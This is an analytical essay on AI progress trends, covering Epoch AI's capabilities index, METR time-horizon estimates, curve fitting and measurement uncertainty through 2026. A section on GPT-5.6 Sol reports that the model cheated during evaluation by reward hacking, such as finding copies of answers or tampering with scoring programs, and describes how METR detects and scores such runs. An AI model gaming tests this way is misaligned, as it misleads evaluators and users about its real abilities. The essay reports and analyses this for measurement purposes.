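Progress may also have sped up gradually. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Epoch AI post that introduced the method behind the index, acknowledges that a single break is a simple case and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

### Predicting results the curve has not seen

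In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a stricter test with more candidate curves. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and used it to predict the later results, then added the next result to the fit and repeated the process through the end of the data. They measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and result, and mainly compared the curves on predictions up to six months ahead. This procedure needs no separate penalty for flexibility, because a curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly.

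They tried eight curves. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time, and the other letters are quantities to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | Growth it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | At most one change of pace |
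| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Pace rises by equal percentages |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | Infinite at the date t0 |

The researchers fitted the curves to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon from Time Horizon 1.1, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. Because they took the logarithm of METR's horizons, an exponential curve on that metric means the horizon itself grows superexponentially.

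On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The speed-up remained when the researchers kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also remained when they filled in scores for the days between releases, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

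Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each metric, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than it is of the current growth rate. The split also benefits from the researchers' hindsight in 2026, since a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known that reasoning models were worth treating as a separate group. Epoch AI adds that the label is imprecise, because companies also began using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) within the same few months.

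A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. Models taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. The researchers suggest that companies have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the speed-up partly reflects gains in the kinds of work companies have trained their models to do. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break in the trend.

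The three metrics that did accelerate are also less independent than they look. All of them lean towards programming and mathematics, and the ECI includes benchmarks from both fields. If companies got better at training for tests in these fields in 2024, all three metrics would rise.

### A jump in level and a steeper slope

By September 2026 there were enough reasoning models to fit a line to them alone. Epoch AI used 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting models from the older group, and found that scores grew by 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 for the others. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year is a doubling every 130 days, almost the same as METR's figure since 2023. This agreement adds little evidence, because the conversion came from comparing the two measures.

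About a quarter of the gap between the two lines in June 2026 came from a one-time jump, and the rest came from faster growth afterwards. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the older line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. By 9 June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162.0, while the older line, extended at the same slope, would have reached 143.7, a gap of about 18 points.

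The jump also helps explain why the earlier test put the break in April 2024, five months before these models came out. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher scores. The two lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 would cross in early February 2024.

However, reasoning models may not account for the whole speed-up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no other non-reasoning model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher almost a year later. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained another 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. The old pace of 6 points a year is therefore an average of one nearly flat year and one fast year. Some of the speed-up in early 2024 may have come from other companies catching up with an unusually strong model and then passing it. This explanation is tentative because the scores from this period are imprecise,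 with a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 120.8 to 130.1.

### Lasting change or one-time gain

Forecasters disagree about whether the faster pace will last. Those who expect it to fade argue that companies began with very little reinforcement learning and could increase it without spending much more. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training a model, a company can increase it tenfold while raising the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third to about eleven times. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. Letting models reason for longer is limited in the same way, since each extra step costs money whenever someone uses the model.

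On this view, growth should return to roughly its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027. If horizons doubled every 88.6 days during 2024 and 2025 and every 196.5 days afterwards, they would stay about 23 times as long as the old trend predicts, a lead of about two and a half years.

Those who expect the faster pace to last can answer that reinforcement learning is only one source of progress, and that companies may find new methods before its gains run out. AI systems may also speed up research. The paper behind the ECI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), presents its method partly as a way to detect this kind of acceleration. But AI assistance probably did not cause the change in 2024, because models at the time helped little with AI research. The more recent claim about Anthropic concerns progress since October 2025.

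METR's horizons are a poor test of these predictions for 2026. METR warned in January that even the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The ECI is more useful because the December 2025 fit gives both a fast and a slow rate and excludes later models. The projections below start from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 on 11 December 2025, and run to the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

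| | ECI on 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster pace continues (15.5 points a year) | 162.7 |
| Earlier pace returns at once (8.3 points a year) | 159.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) |

The result almost exactly matches the faster projection. The slower projection falls just outside Claude Fable 5's interval, but GPT-5.2 Pro's score is also uncertain by about two points in either direction, so six months of data cannot rule out a partial slowdown. A longer comparison gives a similar rate. The index rose 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year.

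The simplest version of the one-time-gain argument, that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, fits the data poorly. Redwood Research had suggested in 2025 that o3 might be such a jump. If the index had grown at the old pace of 8.3 points a year after o3, it would have reached about 157 in June 2026, more than five points below the actual record. A more gradual slowdown that began in mid-2026 or has yet to begin remains plausible.

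Such a fade would be hard to see at first. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by mid-August 2026, but o1 had held the record for more than three months without a lasting slowdown. Epoch AI's central prediction for a new record on 12 November 2026 was 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. If growth had fallen back to 8.3 points a year immediately after Claude Fable 5, a new record on that date would have been about 166, which is inside the interval. At that pace, records would not fall below the interval until about March 2027. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on 4 November, so scores published since then are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

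## GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6: single results read as verdicts on the trend

A line fitted to results from a dozen models averages out some of the error in each result, but readers usually draw conclusions from fewer. Between August 2025 and February 2026, METR published three results that people quickly used to judge the trend. The first, for GPT-5, seemed to rule out very fast growth. The other two, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, seemed to show that growth had sped up.

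### GPT-5 and the case against very fast growth

METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, near the upper edge of its forecasts. A reply to tdko gives the 95% interval as 1 to 4.5 hours. The previous leaders were Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes, and o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes.

The pace implied by GPT-5's result depends on which earlier model it is compared with. o3 came out 113 days before GPT-5, and the increase in time horizon from 92 to 137 minutes is 0.57 doublings, or one doubling every 197 days, which is close to the long-run trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 164 days before GPT-5 with a horizon of 59 minutes, which gives one doubling every 135 days. The result therefore fits both readings that Redwood Research offered at the time: a faster pace throughout 2025, or a single jump at o3 followed by the old pace.

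Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours was possible by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and got their largest training runs to work well. Starting from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, the horizon would have had to double about every 68 days. GPT-5's whole interval lies below eight hours, so the result is good evidence that OpenAI had not released a model with a horizon that long.

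Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He expected the horizon to double around every 170 days over the next two years. At that pace, going from GPT-5's 137 minutes to two working weeks (80 hours) takes 5.1 doublings, or 2.4 years, which ends around the start of 2028. The 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, so reaching a working month would take 8.6 doublings, or about four years. He gave a 25% chance that the 80% horizon would reach a month by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require a doubling every 96 days.

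A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of one model, since OpenAI might have cared more about matching its competitors with a cheap product than about building the best model it could. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research that most of his update came from the year as a whole and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up. The objection is stronger against people who relied on GPT-5 alone. One of tdko's readers inferred from GPT-5's price and speed that it was about the size of the earlier GPT-4.1, and that other models had probably used more computing power in training.

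At the end of September, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5's. A reader in tdko's thread took this as a sign that growth was flattening into an S-curve, but admitted that it was one data point and that the next might prove the forecast wrong.

### Claude Opus 4.5: a jump at 50% and none at 80%

In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. That was more than twice GPT-5's horizon. Someone who had bet that horizons would level off before eight hours conceded that they had probably lost the bet.

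The interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR thought the upper end was probably noise from limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original METR paper's main authors wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. At one doubling every 207 days, those two values are six months of progress apart.

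The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some readers concluded that progress at high reliability had stalled. But both of the model's horizons come from one fitted curve, and the ratio between them gives the curve's slope:

β = ln 4 / log2(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has 50% and 80% horizons of 162 and 32 minutes, which give a β of 0.59. Opus 4.5 has horizons of 289 and 27 minutes, which give a β of 0.41. The two curves cross at about 46 minutes, so METR's fit implies that Opus 4.5 was less reliable than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks shorter than that and more reliable on longer ones.

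The flat slope probably reflects an odd pattern of successes. Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. A logistic curve cannot rise as tasks get longer, so it flattens instead. Both the jump and the stall result largely from that fit.

In the replies to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR described an alternative model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems.

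One reader checked the result against other measures by assuming that the larger Opus models had improved since Opus 4 at the same rate as the Sonnet models had from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reader then calculated when each of Opus 4.5's scores would have been expected at that rate.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with its expected date |
|---|---|
| METR 50% horizon | about 4.5 months ahead |
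| Average success rate on METR's tasks | about 2.4 months ahead |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench, with a simple command-line agent | about a week behind |
| METR 80% horizon | about a month behind |

The 50% horizon is the outlier in this comparison. If Opus 4.5 had been only as far ahead as its ECI score suggested, its horizon would have been about 200 minutes instead of 289. The method is rough because it takes the expected rate from a single pair of models. But it shows that much of the apparent lead came from converting scores into a horizon, since the success rate on METR's own tasks gave only about half the lead.

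A few weeks later, METR tested the models on its enlarged suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. GPT-5's estimate rose much more than Opus 4.5's, so the lead of Opus 4.5 shrank from 2.1 times to 1.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 109 days after GPT-5 came out, so the lead corresponds to a doubling every 102 days on the old suite and every 188 days on the new one. The estimates available by the end of January therefore fitted the old trend, although in December Opus 4.5 could have been used as proof of a faster one.

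### How much depends on a few tasks

On the day METR published the Opus 4.5 estimate, Shashwat Goel argued in *How to game the METR plot* that people were drawing large conclusions from very few tasks. The best models' horizons had spent 2025 between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had 14 tasks in that range. (The Decoder turned this into a claim that the test covers only 14 samples. It had 170 tasks.)

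Goel's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every two-to-four-hour task. There were only six of these, and most were cybersecurity contests. Goel suspected that Anthropic avoided training its models in cybersecurity for safety reasons.

He also pointed out that METR had published descriptions of the tasks. A company could raise its score, intentionally or not, by training on similar problems. Most tasks in the critical range involved cybersecurity or machine learning, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was improving its coding models in both areas.

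His last objection was that the method produces exponential growth almost automatically. He estimated horizons using only each model's overall success rate and the same slope for every model, and got the same straight line on a logarithmic chart.

The mathematics behind this is short. If the slope is fixed, the horizon that makes the results most probable is the one at which the predicted number of successes equals the observed number. If the tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, with ρ tasks for each doubling of length, then

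number of successes = ρ × log2 h + a constant

so each additional success multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/ρ). Fourteen tasks between one and four hours is seven per doubling. One more success then raises the horizon by about 10%, and two raise it by about 22%. (This ignores METR's weights for related tasks.) The average success rates that one commenter quotes are 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. On METR's old suite, the last five points doubled the horizon.

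Goel is therefore right that the horizon is mostly a conversion of the overall score, but this doesn't show that the exponential trend is an artefact. The equation gives exponential growth only if the number of successes rises at a steady rate, which the method doesn't guarantee. As one reply put it, the outcome depends on when a new model solves the additional task. If models had solved no new tasks for a year, the horizon would have stopped growing.

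Other replies tested whether the trend depends on the logistic curve. A METR employee replaced the curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated success rates at each task length from nearby tasks only, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The choice of curve matters for a single model, because a fitted curve lets results on very short and very long tasks influence the estimate. But even an error of a factor of two barely changes a trend that spans several orders of magnitude.

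Companies may have trained their models for the critical range. This concern is harder to dismiss, but it does not explain Opus 4.5's result well. Most of that model's gains came on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, and it still did poorly on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, where the cybersecurity contests were concentrated.

The commenters who defended the chart mostly pointed to its six-year record. That record supports the long-run trend but, as another commenter objected, not conclusions about the past few months. The paper's main author disagreed with parts of the post, but he also placed the small number of tasks near the top of his list of reasons why people overrate time horizons. In METR's later note, he added that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. By the calculation above, that is a difference of about one task.

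### Claude Opus 4.6 and the March correction

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR added it to the chart on 20 February with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. That was 2.7 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, released 73 days before Opus 4.6. At face value, the doubling time had fallen from 188 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 to 51 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In the same update, GPT-5.3-Codex scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.2. tdko thought the pair of results was probably noise. Lee wrote that the Opus 4.6 score had done much to create the impression that progress was accelerating.

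On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Alexander Barry explains the mistake in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The fit should maximise the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed passes and fails). METR's code had instead maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²

The second term penalizes steep curves. Statisticians often add such a term, called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise. Here it made every curve slightly too flat.

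A curve that is too flat shifts the horizon up for strong models and down for weak ones. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, and the suite has few tasks long enough that it would usually fail. The fitted curve has to pass near that 80% point, and its slope determines where success drops to 50%. With a β of 0.6, that happens at 9.9 hours. With a β of 0.55, it happens at 11.5 hours, which is 16% later. For a weak model, most of the evidence is failures on tasks beyond its horizon. If it succeeds on 20% of 20-minute tasks, the same flattening moves its horizon from 4.0 minutes down to 3.5.

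The mistake therefore made strong models look better and weak ones worse, which exaggerated the pace of progress. METR found that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The correction also generally raised 80% horizons. METR's code still contains the penalty, but with the 10 replaced by 100,000, so it has no practical effect.

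### Why the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours

The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. Lee reported that METR's page in April gave Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate.

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, because the failures limit how high the estimated horizon can go. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When a random sample used to calculate the interval leaves out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve can extend to 60 hours or more. The lower end of the interval is more certain because the model solved so many tasks of up to a few hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8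 or 20.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of this interval, which hid how far above the trend Opus 4.6 might be. The post also shows that the easiest third of the suite's 228 tasks adds almost no information about the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of under four minutes and 94% of the time on tasks of roughly 16 minutes to an hour. Lawrence Chan of METR replied that the model's real horizon was best described as beyond what the suite could accurately measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the suite "nearly saturated".

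When so few long tasks constrain the curve, results on short ones can distort it. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there can make the fitted slope much shallower. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This can only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, because the fitted curve became steeper.

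Barry tried several other reasonable choices, and most of them also lowered the 50% estimate:

- **One slope for all models.** This version predicted results on unseen task families better than any other he tried. It gives Opus 4.6 about 8.4 hours.
- **Private tasks only.** The horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few public machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.
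- **Errors in human times.** The longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated. A rough adjustment for this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, but Barry could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

All of these values fall inside the published interval, and they suggest the true figure is more likely to be below 12 hours than the interval's long upper end implies.

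### Testing one result against three baselines

Opus 4.6 came out 182 days after GPT-5. If GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, as METR estimated on the newer suite, a trend with doubling time D predicts

214 × 2^(182/D) minutes

for Opus 4.6. The three baselines are the 207-day trend from the original paper and METR's January fits to models since 2023 and since 2024. The last column converts the gap between the prediction and the corrected estimate of 12 hours into time, using each baseline's own doubling time.

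| Baseline doubling time | Predicted horizon | Opus 4.6 at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 6.6 hours | 180 days ahead |
| 130.8 days | 9.4 hours | 47 days ahead |
| 88.6 days | 14.8 hours | 27 days behind |

The estimate lies between the second and third predictions, closest to the one from the fastest baseline. But the interval of 5 to 66 hours contains all three. Opus 4.6 would be almost three months behind the 207-day line at the lower end of the interval and nearly two years ahead of it at the upper end. The interval also contains the 7.5 hours implied by the 170-day doubling time Greenblatt expected in August. The result therefore can't be used to choose between these trends.

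Even with the best estimate, the favoured baseline depends on the analysis. The next table shows the doubling time implied by each estimate for Opus 4.6, with GPT-5 held at 214 minutes.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Implied doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 14.5 hours | 90 days |
| Corrected | 12.0 hours | 104 days |
| One slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 148 days |
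| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 166 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 180 days |

In February, the result seemed to confirm the 89-day trend almost exactly. On private tasks alone, it would have looked much closer to the original trend. Some of these changes would also shift GPT-5's horizon, but Barry found that they generally affected other models less than Opus 4.6.

GPT-5's horizon is an uncertain starting point too, with an interval of 117 to 480 minutes on the newer suite. The three baselines predict 3.6, 5.1 and 8.1 hours from the lower end, all below the measured 12 hours, and 14.7, 21 and 33 hours from the upper end, all above it. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the models share the same tasks and METR therefore expects comparisons between them to be a little more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

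GPT-5's 214 minutes also predates the March correction, while the Opus 4.6 value includes it. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by 10%, the three predictions become 5.9, 8.4 and 13.3 hours, and Opus 4.6's measured horizon still lies between the last two. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by 20%, the largest reduction METR reported for any recent model, the fastest baseline predicts 11.8 hours, which almost exactly matches Opus 4.6's measured horizon.

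Choosing a different starting model has a larger effect. From Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, 73 days earlier, the three baselines predict 6.8, 7.9 and 9.4 hours. The 12-hour result is above all three, so a reader could call the same result a break with even the fastest trend. A forecaster should therefore start from a trend line fitted to all the models rather than from the previous model's result.

Using results from every model helps estimate the pace of progress but doesn't settle the shape of the curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's newer data up to GPT-5.2: exponential growth, two kinds of superexponential growth, and growth that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. One of the original paper's authors replied that the results since 2019 should favour exponential or slightly faster growth. The post's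 author then added the older data, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

The baselines separate slowly. The 131-day and 89-day lines take about nine months to move a factor of two apart, and the 207-day and 131-day lines take about a year. METR's usual margin of error for a single model was also a factor of two in each direction before its task suite began to saturate. A result from the autumn of 2026 could therefore have told the two faster trends apart only if METR had measured it at least as precisely as it once measured models with horizons of an hour or two. That would have required many more tasks lasting days.

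## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol: results beyond the range of the test

METR's suite still lacked those longer tasks when stronger models arrived. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In June, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. In November, METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks.

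### Five tasks at the top of the scale

Only five of the old suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. The part of Mythos Preview's interval above 30 hours therefore comes from extending a fitted curve past the longest task.

Five tasks can reveal little about an agent's horizon, as METR's logistic formula shows. The table gives the formula's predicted success rates on 16-hour tasks for agents with different horizons, assuming a typical slope (β) of 0.6.

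| 50% horizon | Predicted success on 16-hour tasks | Expected passes out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 2.5 |
| 32 hours | 65% | 3.2 |
| 64 hours | 77% | 3.8 |
| 128 hours | 86% | 4.3 |

Raising the time horizon from 16 hours to 128 would take about 20 months at the original trend's pace of one doubling every seven months, but it would add fewer than two passes. Luck alone can easily change the total by one. METR runs each task six times, but this helps less than it seems to, because an agent that solves a task once will often solve it every time. By a rough calculation, telling a 32-hour horizon from a 64-hour one would take about 50 unrelated tasks of this length.

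METR staff had given similar warnings about Claude Opus 4.6. In a post that Lee quotes, METR's David Rein insisted that he and his colleagues meant it when they called the measurement "extremely noisy".

### What a lower bound can rule out

A lower bound on the horizon sets an upper limit on the doubling time. If the best horizon grows from h0 to h over T days, the average doubling time is

D = T / log2(h / h0)

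If the data show only that h is at least L, then D is at most T / log2(L / h0).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a useful starting point because it was the newest model in METR's March 2025 fit, so no later model influenced that trend line. Its horizon was about an hour, and METR added Mythos Preview to the chart 438 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. Growth from one hour to 16 hours is four doublings, so the doubling time is 110 days or less. Using 8.5 hours, the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval, raises that limit to 142 days.

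| Baseline doubling time | Predicted horizon on 8 May 2026 | Position relative to the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 4.3 hours | Below |
| 130.8 days | 10 hours | Inside |
| 88.6 days | 31 hours | Inside |

The 207-day trend could still be right if both measurements had large errors in opposite directions, which is possible but unlikely. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was two hours and Mythos Preview's was 8.5 hours, the limit would rise to 210 days.

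The results set no similar limit on how fast the trend could be. The interval's upper end corresponds to a doubling every 76 days. A true horizon of 200 hours would correspond to a doubling every 57 days, but METR could not have distinguished it from a horizon of 55 hours, because the formula predicts only about one more pass on the five longest tasks at 200 hours than at 55.

The Mythos Preview result is strong evidence against the old seven-month pace. It is almost no evidence about whether progress sped up again in 2026, because it is compatible with both the 131-day and 89-day trend lines that METR had already drawn in January. Many readers saw more in the result than this, and Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes a weekend of excitement on X, including a suggestion that AI was "taking off".

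### Did Mythos Preview break the graph?

The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph, so that the graph could no longer measure the limits of AI capabilities. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called this a red herring. He accepted that the model solves basically all of METR's tasks, but only if the standard is a 50% success rate. He argued that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95%.

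He is right about the room. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6, the fitted curve gives these horizons at stricter reliability levels:

| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

METR has many more tasks that take about three hours than tasks that take 16. At one doubling every 110 days, an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours would reach 16 hours after 2.3 doublings, or about eight months.

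However, the 80% horizon doesn't address Wildeford's worry about the hardest tasks a model can do at all, because it estimates which tasks a model can do fairly reliably. For some risks, success on half of all attempts may be enough.

Accurately measuring horizons at much stricter levels, such as 99%, would need a different set of new tasks. METR says it would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to show a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% do. Marcus objects that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether those curves will keep going. His objection is fair, since the similarity between the 50% and 80% trends is partly a product of the fitted curve.

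How much the 50% threshold matters depends on how people use the agent. A reader who commented on Marcus's post noted that a system with a 50% success rate is very useful to someone who can check each result and throw away the failures, but disastrous if its output goes straight to a customer.

The rise looks steeper on an ordinary scale than on a logarithmic one, although the same reader thought that the logarithmic scale made it look dramatic and that an ordinary scale would show steady, incremental gains. On an ordinary scale tall enough to show 16 hours, all the progress from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fit into the bottom sixteenth of the chart.

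Marcus also cited a chart by Ramez Naam that showed Mythos Preview close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a better reply to Wildeford than the 80% horizon, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks to its index. But the index has grown quickly since 2024, so being on trend is little reassurance to anyone alarmed by the trend itself. If the index rises 15.5 points a year and horizons double with every five points, they would double every 118 days. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon would have grown to about 13 hours by 8 May.

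Marcus also argues that the growth can't last indefinitely. A baby that doubles in weight in its first four months doesn't keep growing at that rate, and he expects AI to be limited too, by energy, chips, and training methods that work best where a program can check the answer. Any exponential trend surely slows eventually, but that doesn't help predict when this one will. He also suspected that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters rather than from larger models. METR's results can't show how much each contributed, because METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model and sometimes uses a company's own coding agent.

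### GPT-5.6 Sol and runs with cheating

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The suite had too few long tasks, just as it had in May, and the model also cheated. Cheating, or reward hacking, means getting a task marked as solved without doing it as intended, for example by finding a copy of the answer or tampering with the scoring program.

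METR looks for cheating in every evaluation. It searches the runs for keywords, has language models flag suspicious ones, and adds others that its staff notice. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended mainly on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
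| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Lines that start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and double every 207, 131 and 89 days had reached about 5, 13 and 45 hours by late June. Depending on the scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly behind the 131-day line or far ahead of the 89-day line. It ranks just below Claude Opus 4.6 if its figure is 11.3 hours, and above the whole interval for Mythos Preview if its figure is 71 hours.

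A simple example shows how one set of runs can produce such different horizons. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves 40 honestly, fails 20 honestly, and cheats on 40. (These numbers are invented and are not METR's.)

| Treatment of the 40 runs with cheating | Success rate | Horizon if β is 0.6 | Horizon if β is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours | 8 hours |
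| Leave them out | 67% | 36 hours | 53 hours |
| Count them as successes | 80% | 79 hours | 177 hours |

A flatter curve spreads the results further apart, because the same change in success rate corresponds to a larger change in the horizon. With a β of 0.4, close to the value for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest horizon is 22 times the lowest.

The suite has so few long tasks that cheating on several of them is enough to make the result depend mostly on how those runs are scored. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also failed dozens of long tasks without cheating, a few disputed runs would have changed the estimate only slightly.

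Each rule also has a bias. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The rule is still reasonable for a buyer who wants honest work.

Leaving the runs out avoids that judgement, but requires assuming that the model would have done as well on those runs as on the rest. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimated horizon will be too long. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass by any means, which matters for security but is a poor measure of useful work. All three rules also depend on METR catching the cheating, since a missed case counts as a success.

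METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Averaging them would not help, because they measure different things and METR cannot tell from the runs what the model would have done without the shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts and rerunning the tasks would be better. Even the strictest estimate is more than twice what the 207-day line predicts, which is consistent with the evidence from Mythos Preview. But the GPT-5.6 Sol results don't show which of the two faster lines fits better.

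### METR's update of November 2026

METR published its new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Its full title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". The paper uses a new task suite, TH2, and a capability index called the MCI.

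*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, along with more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results secondhand, citing a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

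The reported horizon of about a week is consistent with the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 556 days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 5.3 times in that period, or once every 104 days. Since "about a week" is imprecise, the horizon could also be 30 or 50 hours, which would give doubling times of 113 and 99 days. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing roughly tenfold a year.

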